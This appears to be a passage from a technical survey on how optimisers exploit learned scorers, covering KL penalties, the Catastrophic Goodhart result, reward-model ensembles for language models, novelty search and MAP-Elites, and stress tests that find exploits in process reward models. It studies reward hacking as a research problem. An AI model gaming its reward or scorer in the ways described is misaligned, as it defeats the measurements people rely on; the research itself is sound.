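MIRA achieved about 8% of DNO's gain. A search that changed nothing would have shown almost no drift, so the CMMD result is hard to separate from MIRA's lack of progress. Picking the best of 50 ordinary pictures gave a higher target score in a third of the time. With 45 prompts, the gap between 55.6% and 60.0% is two pictures. The table does contain clear evidence that DNO exploited its scorer, even with its noise penalty on. DNO's aesthetics score rose by 3.7 points, yet GPT-4o preferred its pictures less than half the time.

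The evidence for MIRA is stronger in the brightness and darkness tests. MIRA kept about 87% of DNO's gain in brightness and 84% of its gain in darkness, and GPT-4o chose MIRA's pictures in 78% of the brightness comparisons and 64% of the darkness comparisons. But GPT-4o had instructions to favour natural lighting and mark down pictures that were entirely white or black, which would have helped MIRA.

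In a separate rater study on SDXL, a larger generator, the target was HPSv2 and MIRA won only 55.75% of comparisons with DNO. This may be because DNO raised HPSv2 less than it had raised the aesthetics score. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DNO reached an HPSv2 score of 0.287, compared with 0.285 for MIRA and 0.278 for the original generator. The raters' strong preference for MIRA in the first study may therefore be due more to DNO's extreme aesthetics scores than to the type of penalty.

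### What carries over to evolution

Neither study tested its penalty in a fully gradient-free search. Tang and colleagues tried three methods for scorers that supply no gradients, but left the penalty out of those runs, and two of the three still used the generator's gradients. Zhai and colleagues' MIRA has a version for such scorers, but it also needs the generator's gradients.

Penalties on the latent vector and on distance from the start are easy to add to an evolutionary fitness function because they need only the vector. They may have a different effect in evolution than in gradient search. A gradient step changes many numbers in a coordinated way, which can create patterns, whereas mutation adds random noise. Without selection, a mutated vector rescaled to its original length would look like an ordinary random draw. Selection can still build up patterns over hundreds of generations,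 but evolution probably needs the check on length more than gradient search does, and the check on patterns less. The program can also enforce the length exactly, as Jajal and colleagues do with rotations, so there is no penalty weight to set for it.

CMA-ES needs some care because it averages vectors. A single vector of 512 numbers typically has a length of about 22.6, but the average of ten independent ones has a length of about 7, so a picture made from the centre of the search distribution may be poor even if all ten parents were ordinary.

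Output penalties are harder to transfer. A GAN usually makes one picture from each latent vector, so the KL divergence between two vectors' outputs is zero if the pictures are identical and infinite otherwise. A designer would have to measure the difference between pictures in some other way, for example with the features of a recognition network. That network would be another learned model whose errors the search could exploit.

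### When a KL penalty blocks good pictures

KL penalties are more common in reinforcement learning, where training changes the generator's weights and the penalty limits how far its output distribution moves from the original. Let p_G(x) be the original generator's probability of making picture x. If training maximises the average target score minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible generator makes each picture with a probability proportional to

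p_G(x) exp(S(x)/β)

Suppose two pictures are equally good but the original generator makes one of them 100 times less often. The rarer picture needs a target score higher by β log 100, or about 4.6β, to become as common as the other. The penalty requires this extra score whether the picture is rare because it is malformed or because the original generator was bad at a difficult task.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, tested this with a counting task. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw between one and nine objects and then asked it for ten. Training without a KL penalty raised the success rate from the original model's 1% to 28%. With a weak penalty (β = 0.01) the rate was almost the same, at 27%, but with a stronger one (β = 0.04) it was only 9%, so the stronger penalty blocked most of a real improvement.

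GARDO, their alternative, applies the KL penalty only to pictures that score suspiciously better on the target than on two other scorers. For each picture, the program calculates the share of the batch that it beats on the target score, and subtracts its average share on the other two. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the target but an average of 30% on the others gets 0.65. The program penalises roughly the 10% of pictures with the largest differences. It also replaces the reference model with the current one at least every 100 training steps, so the penalty doesn't keep pulling the generator back to where it began. A generator trained with GARDO and a diversity bonus drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time.

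The target in the main experiments was GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the requested objects in the requested numbers, colours and positions. HPSv3, a learned model of human preferences, was one of the control scorers. GRPO and DiffusionNFT are two reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Training | Steps | GenEval (target) | HPSv3 (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 0.63 | 9.70 |
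| GRPO, no penalty | 2,000 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GRPO, GARDO without diversity bonus | 2,000 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| DiffusionNFT, no penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 |
| DiffusionNFT, KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 |
| DiffusionNFT, KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 |
| DiffusionNFT, GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 12.17 |

The 1,200-step run is the most informative because its target score is close to that of the run without a penalty, but its control score is 10.04 instead of 5.66. The penalty therefore did more than slow training, but it did not prevent all the damage. Between 400 and 1,200 steps, the HPSv3 score fell and a separate aesthetics score dropped from 4.87 to 4.55, compared with 5.07 for the original generator. This fits a 2026 finding that a KL penalty mostly delays exploitation.

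With GRPO, selective penalties gave a higher target score than the uniform penalty, but a lower HPSv3 score than the original generator. GARDO may therefore still allow some exploitation. An evolutionary search could likewise apply a distance penalty only to candidates that rank much higher on the target score than on other scorers. Those scorers would then affect selection, so they could no longer serve as controls.

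### When a few errors are enormous

A KL penalty can also fail, depending on how quickly large errors become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this for scores of the form used earlier, s = q + e, where q is quality and e is error. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential function as the errors grow. A normal distribution is light-tailed because this probability falls much faster.

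Suppose the generator's average score is zero and training moves a probability of 10/t to outputs whose errors exceed a large threshold t. This raises the average score by roughly 10 or more, because each of those outputs adds at least t. The table gives the KL divergence when errors are heavy-tailed, exceeding t with probability 1/t³, and when they follow a standard normal distribution.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above it after training | KL divergence, heavy-tailed errors | KL divergence, normal errors |
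|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | about 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | about 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | about 5,000,000 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the divergence shrinks towards zero as the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme. This holds for any gain in average score, not just 10, so the average can rise without limit with almost no penalty. Quality need not improve at all, because nearly all the outputs are the same as before and the rest score highly only because of error. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, the best generator's average quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

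They also prove a version without any KL penalty, in which a search keeps only candidates that score above a threshold. This is closer to evolutionary selection. If the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average quality of the survivors returns to the population average as the threshold rises, so the strictest selection is no better than picking at random.

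An evolutionary search usually returns a single winner, so one extreme output can't go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary ones. But a penalty on improbability can fail here too if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the fitness function subtracts −λ ln p, where p is the probability of an error as large as the candidate's. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, an error of 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion, so the penalty is about 21λ. Even at λ = 10, the candidate gains 1,000 points and loses only 207. With normal errors, the penalty for an error of size t is roughly λt²/2, which soon exceeds the gain of t.

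The errors of real scorers may not be this extreme. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language, one with 30,000 random texts and the other with both random texts and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one set of random texts was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring text and found nothing extreme enough to produce the catastrophic result. They did not test image scorers. A scorer that outputs a probability between 0 and 1, as in the fashion search by Grabe and colleagues, can't have unlimited errors. This rules out the worst case but not ordinary exploitation.

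Light-tailed errors are not enough if the errors depend on quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the scorer makes errors only on candidates within one standard deviation of the average. These errors have a standard deviation of 2, so the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre candidates that the scorer overrates. However strict the selection, the average quality of the selected candidates can't rise above 1, even though candidates of quality 3 or 4 exist and the scorer rates them correctly.

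## Is an ensemble of scorers harder to exploit than one?

A distance penalty can't correct a scorer that overrates ordinary candidates close to the training data. One remedy is to rate every candidate with a group of scorers, called an ensemble, in the hope that if one overrates a picture, the others won't. Ensembles have reduced exploitation in several experiments but haven't ended it, and the benefit depends heavily on whether the scorers make the same mistakes.

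### Four ways to combine scores

Suppose m scorers rate a candidate x, and Sᵢ(x) is the rating from scorer i. Four rules are common:

- The mean is (1/m) Σ Sᵢ(x).
- The minimum is the lowest of the m ratings.
- The mean minus a multiple of the spread is the mean minus λ times the variance of the m ratings, so it penalises candidates on which the scorers disagree.
- For summed ranks, each scorer ranks the whole population from best to worst, and the candidate with the lowest total wins.

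Take two candidates and three scorers. U gets ratings of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66, and V gets 1.00, 0.60 and 0.50.

| Rule | U | V | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.680 | 0.700 | V |
| Minimum | 0.660 | 0.500 | U |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.680 | 0.677 | U |
| Summed ranks (lower is better) | 4 | 5 | U |

If the first scorer mistakenly rated V at 100, V's mean would rise to 33.7, but U would still win under the other three rules. The mean is therefore the rule most vulnerable to a single scorer that makes rare, enormous errors.

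The minimum and the variance only make sense if the scorers share a scale. If one scorer's ratings run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 10, the first will usually supply the minimum and the second will have little effect. Ranks avoid this problem, but they ignore the size of a lead, so being ahead by 0.001 counts as much as being ahead by 0.5. A candidate's rank also depends on the rest of the population, so the program has to rank old and new candidates together to compare them.

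### Why shared errors limit the benefit

Suppose all m scorers estimate the same quality, each error has standard deviation σ, and any two scorers' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean's error is

[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m²

and its standard deviation is therefore

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

The table gives this standard deviation as a multiple of σ.

| Scorers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
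|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

When the correlation between the scorers' errors is ρ = 0.6, averaging five scorers removes less than a fifth of the error, and averaging any larger number still removes less than a quarter. Replacing the five with a more varied set that lowers ρ to 0.3 reduces the error more than adding fifteen scorers of the same kind.

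In the selection model used earlier, the best of 1,000 candidates under one scorer had a quality of 2.29 and an error of 2.29. Averaging five scorers with independent errors raises the winner's quality to 2.96 and lowers its error to 0.59. If the scorers' errors are correlated at ρ = 0.6, the winner's quality is 2.50 and its error is 1.70, of which about 1.50 is common to all five scorers.

The other rules can't remove this common part either. If every scorer overrates a picture by the same amount, the minimum rises by that amount and the variance doesn't change. When the errors are independent and normally distributed, the minimum is a worse estimate than the mean. With five scorers, its error has a standard deviation of 0.67σ, compared with 0.45σ for the mean. The minimum is more useful when one scorer occasionally makes a very large error that the others don't.

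The correlation ρ may also be higher on the pictures the search selects than on ordinary outputs, so a designer who measures it on ordinary outputs could underestimate it. The search selects for pictures that raise the combined score, including any that all the scorers overrate.

### Copies of one scorer

The clearest tests of ensembles come from language models, where a learned scorer is usually called a reward model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled the preferred answer in each pair, and they trained much smaller reward models to predict those labels. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels, because people often disagree about such choices. Each ensemble had five small models trained on the same data. They differed only in their random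 seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

They then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, using one small model or all five, and had the large model judge the winners. The ensembles improved the final result over the average single scorer by about 30% with accurate labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, however, the mean rule eventually gave worse answers as selection became stronger, while the minimum and variance rules did not.

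The results were weaker when the researchers used the scores to train the language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The minimum and variance rules reduced the decline in quality but didn't prevent it. Adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) stopped the decline without notably reducing performance. A single scorer needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final result noticeably worse.

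This is good evidence that ensembles help against errors that vary with the random seed. However, the large model supplied both the labels and the final judgement. If it had a bias that people would object to, such as a preference for long answers, the small models could all learn it, and the experiment would count it as quality. Real preference data can contain such biases too, and five copies trained on it would probably share them.

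*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested how much the members of an ensemble need to differ. Some ensembles used reward models with different random seeds from the start of pretraining, the long initial training on general text, while in others the seeds differed only in the later training on preferences. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles did better than the others. Even those didn't eliminate exploitation, because all their members had similar patterns of error.

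Later work has looked for ensembles that need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three separate output layers, so the three scorers shared almost the whole network. Under PPO this did better than a single scorer and about as well as three full reward models. One explanation is that the full models already shared most of their errors, so sharing the network made little difference. *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews this work, describes a comparison in which separate sets of small trainable add-ons (LoRA) resisted exploitation better than separate output layers. It also describes a method that averages the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions, which made the scores more reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

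### Scorers of different properties

Image searches more often combine scorers of different properties, such as aesthetics and caption match. The correlated-error formula doesn't apply directly to them because they estimate different things. They can also disagree when both are accurate. A beautiful photograph of a cat should score high on aesthetics and low on match with the caption "a dog", so a penalty on disagreement would partly penalise pictures for scoring well on only one property.

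In the selection model, the best of 1,000 candidates has 2.81 of quality and 0.94 of error when the ensemble is three copies of a scorer with independent errors. If the search instead adds three scores for unrelated properties, the winner has 1.32 of quality on each property and 1.32 of error in each score, so half of the fitness is still error, as it was with one scorer. Adding the scores does stop the search from ignoring the other two properties, or damaging them to raise the first.

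*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared single scorers with an ensemble in a search over FLUX's starting noise. For each of the 200 prompts in DrawBench, a varied test set, the search generated pictures from 96 random noise arrays and kept the best. The scorers were an aesthetics model, CLIP's caption match and ImageReward, a model trained on people's ratings and rankings of generated pictures. The ensemble averaged each picture's ranks under the three scorers. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which played no part in the search, then graded the winners from 0 to 100.

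| Scorer used in the search | Aesthetics | CLIP match | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetics | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP match | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| All three, by rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Searching for either aesthetics or caption match slightly lowered the other. The ensemble raised all three scores, but each by less than a search for that score alone. On average, it achieved 57% of the single-scorer gain. The selection model predicts 58% for three independent, equally weighted scores, so the ensemble seems to have divided selection among its members about as expected.

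The ensemble also got the best grade from Gemini. With a local search, which repeatedly moves to the best neighbour of the current noise and is closer to evolution, it scored 87.25, against 86.22 for the best single scorer. But Gemini's grade averages five aspects, including originality and emotional effect, so it may favour a fitness function that covers many qualities, even if the search didn't exploit its scorers any less. In a similar run with 64 search iterations, the ensemble raised originality by 7.8 points, emotional effect by 5.4 and accuracy to the prompt by 4.5. Visual quality rose by only 0.6, and internal consistency didn't change. The ensemble therefore improved what the pictures showed much more than their realism, which was already high.

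A badly chosen member can make an ensemble worse. On T2I-CompBench, which checks whether pictures contain the right colours, shapes, textures, positions, numbers and combinations of these, searching with ImageReward alone beat searching with the ensemble in all six categories. For shapes, the scores were 0.627 with ImageReward, 0.596 with the ensemble and 0.519 without a search. Ma and colleagues blame the aesthetics model, which lowered scores in five of the six categories when used alone. That model doesn't take the prompt as an input, so it can't tell whether a picture has the right number of objects.

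Two of the three scorers also share a network. The aesthetics model is a small addition to the same version of CLIP that measures the caption match, so an image that produces misleading features in CLIP could inflate both scores. Selecting from 96 ordinary pictures would probably not find such an image, but the search by Freiberger and colleagues found CLIP's errors after many generations. An ensemble could therefore look safe in a short random search and still fail in a long evolutionary one.

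In a separate test, Ma and colleagues searched for pictures that a single classifier would confidently assign to a given category. After a certain amount of searching, the Fréchet Inception Distance got worse even though the Inception Score was still improving. Individual pictures remained good, but the set lost variety. Adding more scorers that rate one picture at a time wouldn't directly solve this, because none of them could measure how similar the selected pictures had become.

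### Evolutionary searches with outside judges

Few evolutionary searches over diffusion noise have used several scorers, but some show what one scorer leaves unprotected. He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, introduced EvoSearch, which evolves the starting noise and then the partly denoised pictures or videos. To mutate the starting noise, it computes

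child = √(1 − β²) × parent + β × fresh noise

with β = 0.3. If the parent's numbers have a variance of one, so do the child's, which prevents the drift in length seen in the fashion study.

EvoSearch maximised one learned scorer at a time. For video, this was VideoReward, a model that rates visual quality, motion and how well the video matches the prompt. Separate benchmarks, VBench and VBench-2.0, then measured six properties of videos from two generators, Wan 1.3B and HunyuanVideo 13B.

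| Property | Wan, original | Wan, EvoSearch | Hunyuan, original | Hunyuan, EvoSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes over time | 13.18 | 16.48 | 8.79 | 7.69 |
| Following long prompts | 16.83 | 15.51 | 16.11 | 14.92 |
| Human figures | 82.98 | 86.84 | 90.28 | 94.63 |
| Unusual combinations | 38.08 | 51.57 | 47.89 | 51.37 |
| Physics | 64.44 | 57.50 | 56.10 | 61.54 |
| Aesthetics | 64.01 | 64.35 | 66.31 | 66.75 |
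| Average | 46.59 | 48.71 | 47.58 | 49.48 |

The average rose on both generators, so the search improved more than its own target score. But on Wan, the whole increase came from unusual combinations, such as an owl with the body of a tiger. The other five properties fell slightly overall, with physics down almost seven points. Both generators got worse at following long prompts, although prompt match was part of the target score. Human raters preferred EvoSearch's videos to those from two simpler search methods, but that comparison doesn't show whether a second scorer would have prevented the losses.

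Jajal and colleagues found a more obvious failure when they evolved pictures for small file size. With one evolution strategy, the best picture averaged 18.3 kilobytes, compared with 66.9 for a random search, but many of the strategy's pictures left out important parts of the prompt. File size is a formula, not a learned scorer, but the same failure can happen with any narrow target. A caption-match scorer would be a natural second term here because it measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

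*Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026) combines several scorers in a search for small molecules. The fitness measured how far the predictions of three or six property models were from requested values. It did not include chemical stability, which therefore served as an outside check. Without a search, 88.3% of molecules were stable. The gradient-free searches reduced this only slightly, to 84.5% with a simplified CMA-ES and 85.7% with the paper's own method. A gradient method reduced it to 68.0%, even though it matched the requested properties less closely. The comparison doesn't show whether using several predictors helped, because there was no matching result for one predictor, and no second set of models checked the predicted properties.

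In their image experiments, CMA-ES started from an all-zero vector with a step size of 0.2, so its first noise arrays had only about a fifth of the usual norm. It still reached the highest HPSv2 score of all the methods on a fast version of SDXL, 0.344. The experiments included no other scorer or human ratings, so it is hard to say how much of that score reflects better pictures.

*Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) notes that such searches could produce images that attack scorers, and suggests training more robust scorers on those images. A scorer trained this way could be useful in an ensemble, because its errors should differ from the other members' errors on the images the search tends to find.

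### Training with several rewards at once

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, turned to several scorers after a KL penalty failed to stop exploitation. They used reinforcement learning rather than latent search. The penalty slowed training, but when they compared images by eye from runs with and without it at similar target scores, the generator had exploited the scorer in similar ways. The control scores in the GARDO experiments gave somewhat more support for KL penalties.

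When Liang and colleagues trained only on GenEval, the generator often drew the requested objects correctly but simplified the composition and left out the background. Adding the preference model HPSv2.1 kept the objects correct and restored richer scenes. HPSv2.1 acted as a realism term here because it rewarded parts of the picture that GenEval doesn't score.

They also trained on GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP together, with equal weights. The table compares this with training on each score alone for the same 300 iterations. They turned off guidance, a common setting that strengthens the influence of the prompt, which partly explains why the original scores are low.

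| Generator | Score | Original | Trained on this score alone | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GenEval | 0.201 | 0.976 | 0.924 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | HPSv2.1 | 0.175 | 0.364 | 0.313 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | CLIP | 0.228 | 0.303 | 0.277 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GenEval | 0.156 | 0.639 | 0.499 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2.1 | 0.173 | 0.391 | 0.344 |
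| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 0.225 | 0.343 | 0.290 |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, combined training kept 93% of the gain in GenEval, 73% in HPSv2.1 and 66% in CLIP. On the older generator, it kept only 71% of the GenEval gain. These percentages show how much combining the rewards reduced each gain, but not how much it reduced exploitation, because all three scores were training targets. The evidence for less exploitation consists of sample pictures, with no control scores or human ratings at equal GenEval scores.

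Liang and colleagues report that using several rewards made exploitation milder and delayed it. They recommend stopping early because the shortcuts could still take over with long enough training.

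## Do novelty terms reduce exploitation or help the search find more of it?

A novelty term compares each candidate with others the search has produced and favours those that differ. It can therefore detect when the whole population has settled on one overrated design, which an ensemble would miss because it rates each candidate separately. But selecting for difference also leads the search to more unfamiliar outputs, where learned scorers tend to be least reliable. In most of the experiments so far, novelty terms helped the search find more exploits or more kinds of them.

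A novelty term pushes the search away from earlier candidates, while a distance penalty keeps it near the training data or the starting point. The two can conflict, since the candidate least like the earlier ones may also be the least like the data.

### How novelty search and MAP-Elites work

Novelty search ignores the target score and selects candidates for their novelty alone:

n(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, μᵢ)

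Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k candidates most similar to x, from the current population and an archive of earlier ones, and d measures the difference between two outputs. If k = 3 and the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the novelty is 0.2. A candidate with distances of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 has a novelty of 0.7 and ranks higher, even if it is a malformed picture.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search. According to *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), they tested it on two robotics tasks in which following the score led to dead ends, and it found good solutions faster and more consistently than fitness-based search. Designers often combine novelty with a target score, either by adding the two or by treating them as separate objectives. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) instead limits the search for novelty to regions with fairly high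 scores. That limit would not exclude exploits, because they have high scores by definition.

MAP-Elites uses a grid instead of a novelty score. The designer chooses a few features, such as the age and hair length of a face, and divides their ranges into cells. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a candidate at random from the grid.
2. It mutates a copy.
3. It measures the copy's target score and features, which determine its cell.
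4. It keeps the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the current occupant.

The result is a collection of the best candidate found for each combination of features. Suppose 1,000 candidates from the earlier selection model fall evenly into ten cells. Each cell keeps the best of 100, with an expected quality of 1.77 and an expected error of 1.77, so on average half of each kept score is still error. The highest-scoring of the ten is the candidate that a search without a grid would have returned. If that candidate is an exploit, the grid doesn't remove it, but does stop its descendants from displacing the other nine.

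### A discriminator that marks down the search's own favourites

The most detailed evidence comes from a search over molecules themselves, not latent vectors. Nigam, Friederich and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Genetic Algorithms with Deep Neural Networks for Exploring the Chemical Space*, ran a genetic algorithm on SELFIES strings, a notation in which any sequence of symbols describes a valid molecule. The fitness was

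F(m) = J(m) + βD(m)

The target score J starts with an estimate of how much more readily a molecule dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. It then subtracts penalties for molecules that look hard to make and for rings of more than six atoms. A search can exploit errors in this formula just as it can exploit errors in a neural network. Nigam and colleagues normalised J on 250,000 commercially available molecules from the ZINC database, so their average score is zero.

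D is the output of a discriminator retrained after every generation on 500 molecules from the search and 500 from ZINC. A molecule that survives for many generations keeps appearing in the training set as an example of the search's output, so its D falls, and so does the D of similar molecules. In one run, a molecule made of three linked benzene rings had the highest fitness in generation 5 and had disappeared by generation 16. D is therefore both a realism term, because it is higher for molecules like those in ZINC, and a novelty term, because it is lower for molecules like those the search has been producing.

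| Weight of the discriminator | Generations | Runs | Highest J, averaged over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 100 | 10 | 12.61 |
| β = 10 | 100 | 10 | 13.31 |
| β = 0, but 1,000 whenever J stops improving | 1,000 | 5 | 20.72 |

The difference between the first two rows is about as large as the variation between runs. The third row isn't comparable with them because its runs lasted ten times as long. Nigam and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by plotting the five long runs against ten without a discriminator. The runs with the switching weight again did better. J fell steeply when the weight came on, then recovered and sometimes passed its previous peak.

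The gain came from exploiting J. The highest-scoring molecules contained long chains of sulphur atoms, which Nigam and colleagues describe as chemically irrelevant. They sorted the best molecules from one long run into families and found that the search began with small molecules and later explored several families of large ones, including rings, carbon chains and sulphur chains. Only the sulphur family scored above 20. They then built a molecule of the maximum length from sulphur alone, and its J was 31.79, higher than anything the search had found. The runs without a discriminator also exploited J, but they tended to get stuck at lower scores. The discriminator was meant to keep the search from getting stuck, and in doing so it let the search exploit J further.

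The switching schedule helps explain why the discriminator gave so little protection. Its weight was zero except when J had stalled, so realism did not affect fitness for most of the climb. During a stall, a difference of 0.01 in D counted as much as ten points of J, which was enough to remove the leading family. The search then climbed on J alone from a new starting point.

When Nigam and colleagues instead held β constant, trying 11 values, J stayed at about 12 to 13 until β approached 20. Above that, it dropped abruptly to the database average of zero. An exploit has a J of about 12.5 and a D near 0, while a molecule that the discriminator can't tell from the database has a J of about 0 and a D of about 0.5. The exploit therefore has higher fitness as long as 12.5 is greater than 0.5β, or β is below 25, which roughly accounts for the drop. At β = 10, even a perfect D could not make up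 for the difference in J, so the discriminator could only influence the choice among extreme molecules.

A large constant weight therefore prevented this exploitation, but the average molecule then scored no better on J than one already for sale. Almost no intermediate setting gave realistic molecules with a moderately improved score.

### The same exploit in a replication

Jablonka, Mcilwaine and colleagues (*A reproducibility study of "Augmenting Genetic Algorithms with Deep Neural Networks"*, 2021) reran the published program with a newer version of the SELFIES software. Without the discriminator, the highest J averaged 11.91, and the search again reached these scores mostly with long chains containing sulphur. These molecules averaged about 59 non-hydrogen atoms. Jablonka and colleagues point out that a search can raise J simply by making molecules larger, although very large ones are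 of little use as drugs.

They also measured diversity, which the original study had judged only from the families the search visited. They used the average Tanimoto distance between pairs of molecules, which is one minus the fraction of the pair's combined structural features that both molecules have. Diversity within the population fell as the search went on. After 500 generations, only about 40% of the molecules were distinct at any positive β. High values of β made the population more varied but also held J near zero. The constant discriminator thus created variety mainly by making the molecules resemble a varied database, and did not produce a varied set of high-scoring molecules.

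Replacing the neural network with logistic regression, which uses only a weighted sum of a molecule's properties, gave the same relationship between β and J, so molecules unlike the database were evidently easy to recognise. But the simpler model was worse at penalising long-surviving molecules, and at high β the best molecules changed less from one generation to the next. Promoting novelty therefore seems to require a more flexible discriminator than enforcing realism does.

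Jablonka and colleagues suspect that the discriminator works mainly by rewarding similarity to the database. They reversed its training labels so that it would penalise long-surviving molecules, and J became much less sensitive to β. This test is hard to interpret because reversing the labels should turn D into 1 − D, and subtracting β(1 − D) ranks molecules exactly as adding βD does. If the results differed, some other part of the set-up probably differed too.

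They also tried a more direct novelty term, which switched on the discriminator whenever the best molecules of the last five generations became too similar. This kept similarity below a chosen limit, and with a suitable limit, J was about as high as in their best other runs. But sulphur chains had already exploited J, and they did not check the new molecules with a control scorer, so the more varied set could contain more kinds of exploit.

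### Novelty in latent spaces

*Evolutionary Latent Space Exploration of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Fernandes, Correia and Machado, 2020) searched the latent spaces of GANs trained on digits, clothing and faces. Each candidate was a set of 50 latent vectors, and its fitness was how much the 50 resulting pictures differed from one another. With about 25,000 sets evaluated per run, a genetic algorithm clearly increased diversity, while MAP-Elites barely improved on random sampling. Because the fitness had no target score, the study doesn't show how variety affects exploitation.

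The grid probably explains much of MAP-Elites' poor result. One of the grid's two axes was the average similarity of the pictures, which was also the fitness. Candidates competing for a cell therefore had almost the same fitness, so selection within the cell achieved very little.

The pictures also depended on how the program measured similarity. When it compared them pixel by pixel, the search favoured objects that overlapped as little as possible and faces with different backgrounds. A designer who wanted different kinds of faces might not count a new background as variety, so a search can exploit a novelty term just as it can exploit a target score.

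In *Seeding Diversity into AI Art*, Zammit, Liapis and Yannakakis combined novelty with a learned scorer, CLIP. They started with 50 images from a VQGAN, a generator that builds a picture from a list of numbered patches, and used gradients to improve each image's CLIP match with a caption. They paused this process four times, each time running 50 generations of evolution that selected for novelty and for a better CLIP score than the 15 most similar candidates.

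When the novelty term measured colour, each evolutionary phase raised colour diversity by 43% on average and lowered the CLIP score by 12%. When it used an image-recognition network's features, diversity on that measure rose by 25% and the CLIP score fell by 21%. Most of the added variety disappeared once the gradient steps resumed. Compared with images made without evolution, the final images from the colour version were 6.3% more varied in colour but 11.5% less varied on the recognition network's features, which that version's fitness function did not include. The lower CLIP scores during evolution don't show that exploitation fell, because the pictures also became noisier and no human raters judged them.

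A standard test of MAP-Elites and its variants is to search the latent space of StyleGAN2, and *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) still uses it. CLIP supplies the target score. In *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025), CLIP also supplies the grid features by comparing each image with pairs of captions, such as one for a young child and one for an elderly person. An image that misleads CLIP could therefore get a high score and also appear to fill a new cell. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) reports that such searches can raise the CLIP score by leaving the region of latent space used to train the generator, which produces poor images.

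### Finding more kinds of exploit

*Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (Charity, Memon and colleagues, 2022) is one of two studies that counted exploits directly. It extended the fingerprint research by Bontrager and colleagues, again using evolution in a latent space, but searched for a varied set of images instead of one, favouring images that exposed errors the earlier images in the set had missed. Together, the images in a set exposed more of the matching software's errors than a single evolved image did, including on people whose prints the search had not used. Every match was false, so the extra matches were all exploitation. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of novelty, because having several images is an advantage in itself.

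Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, compared searches with equal budgets. The searches targeted a learned scorer that rates each step of a solution to a maths problem. They edited the text of correct solutions, and an edit counted as an exploit if it raised the average score but made the final answer wrong, according to an automatic check independent of the scorer. The grid had 25 cells, for five kinds of edit at five sizes.

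With 45 evaluations per problem, MAP-Elites found exploits in 40% of the cells, compared with 12% for a search that selected only for the score. Random edits reached 48%. Novelty therefore helped the search find a wider range of exploits, but on such a small grid, random edits without any selection could do as well. When Shihab and Afrin trained the scorer to resist the exploits they had found, training on the MAP-Elites collection worked no better than training on random edits or on only the strongest exploits.

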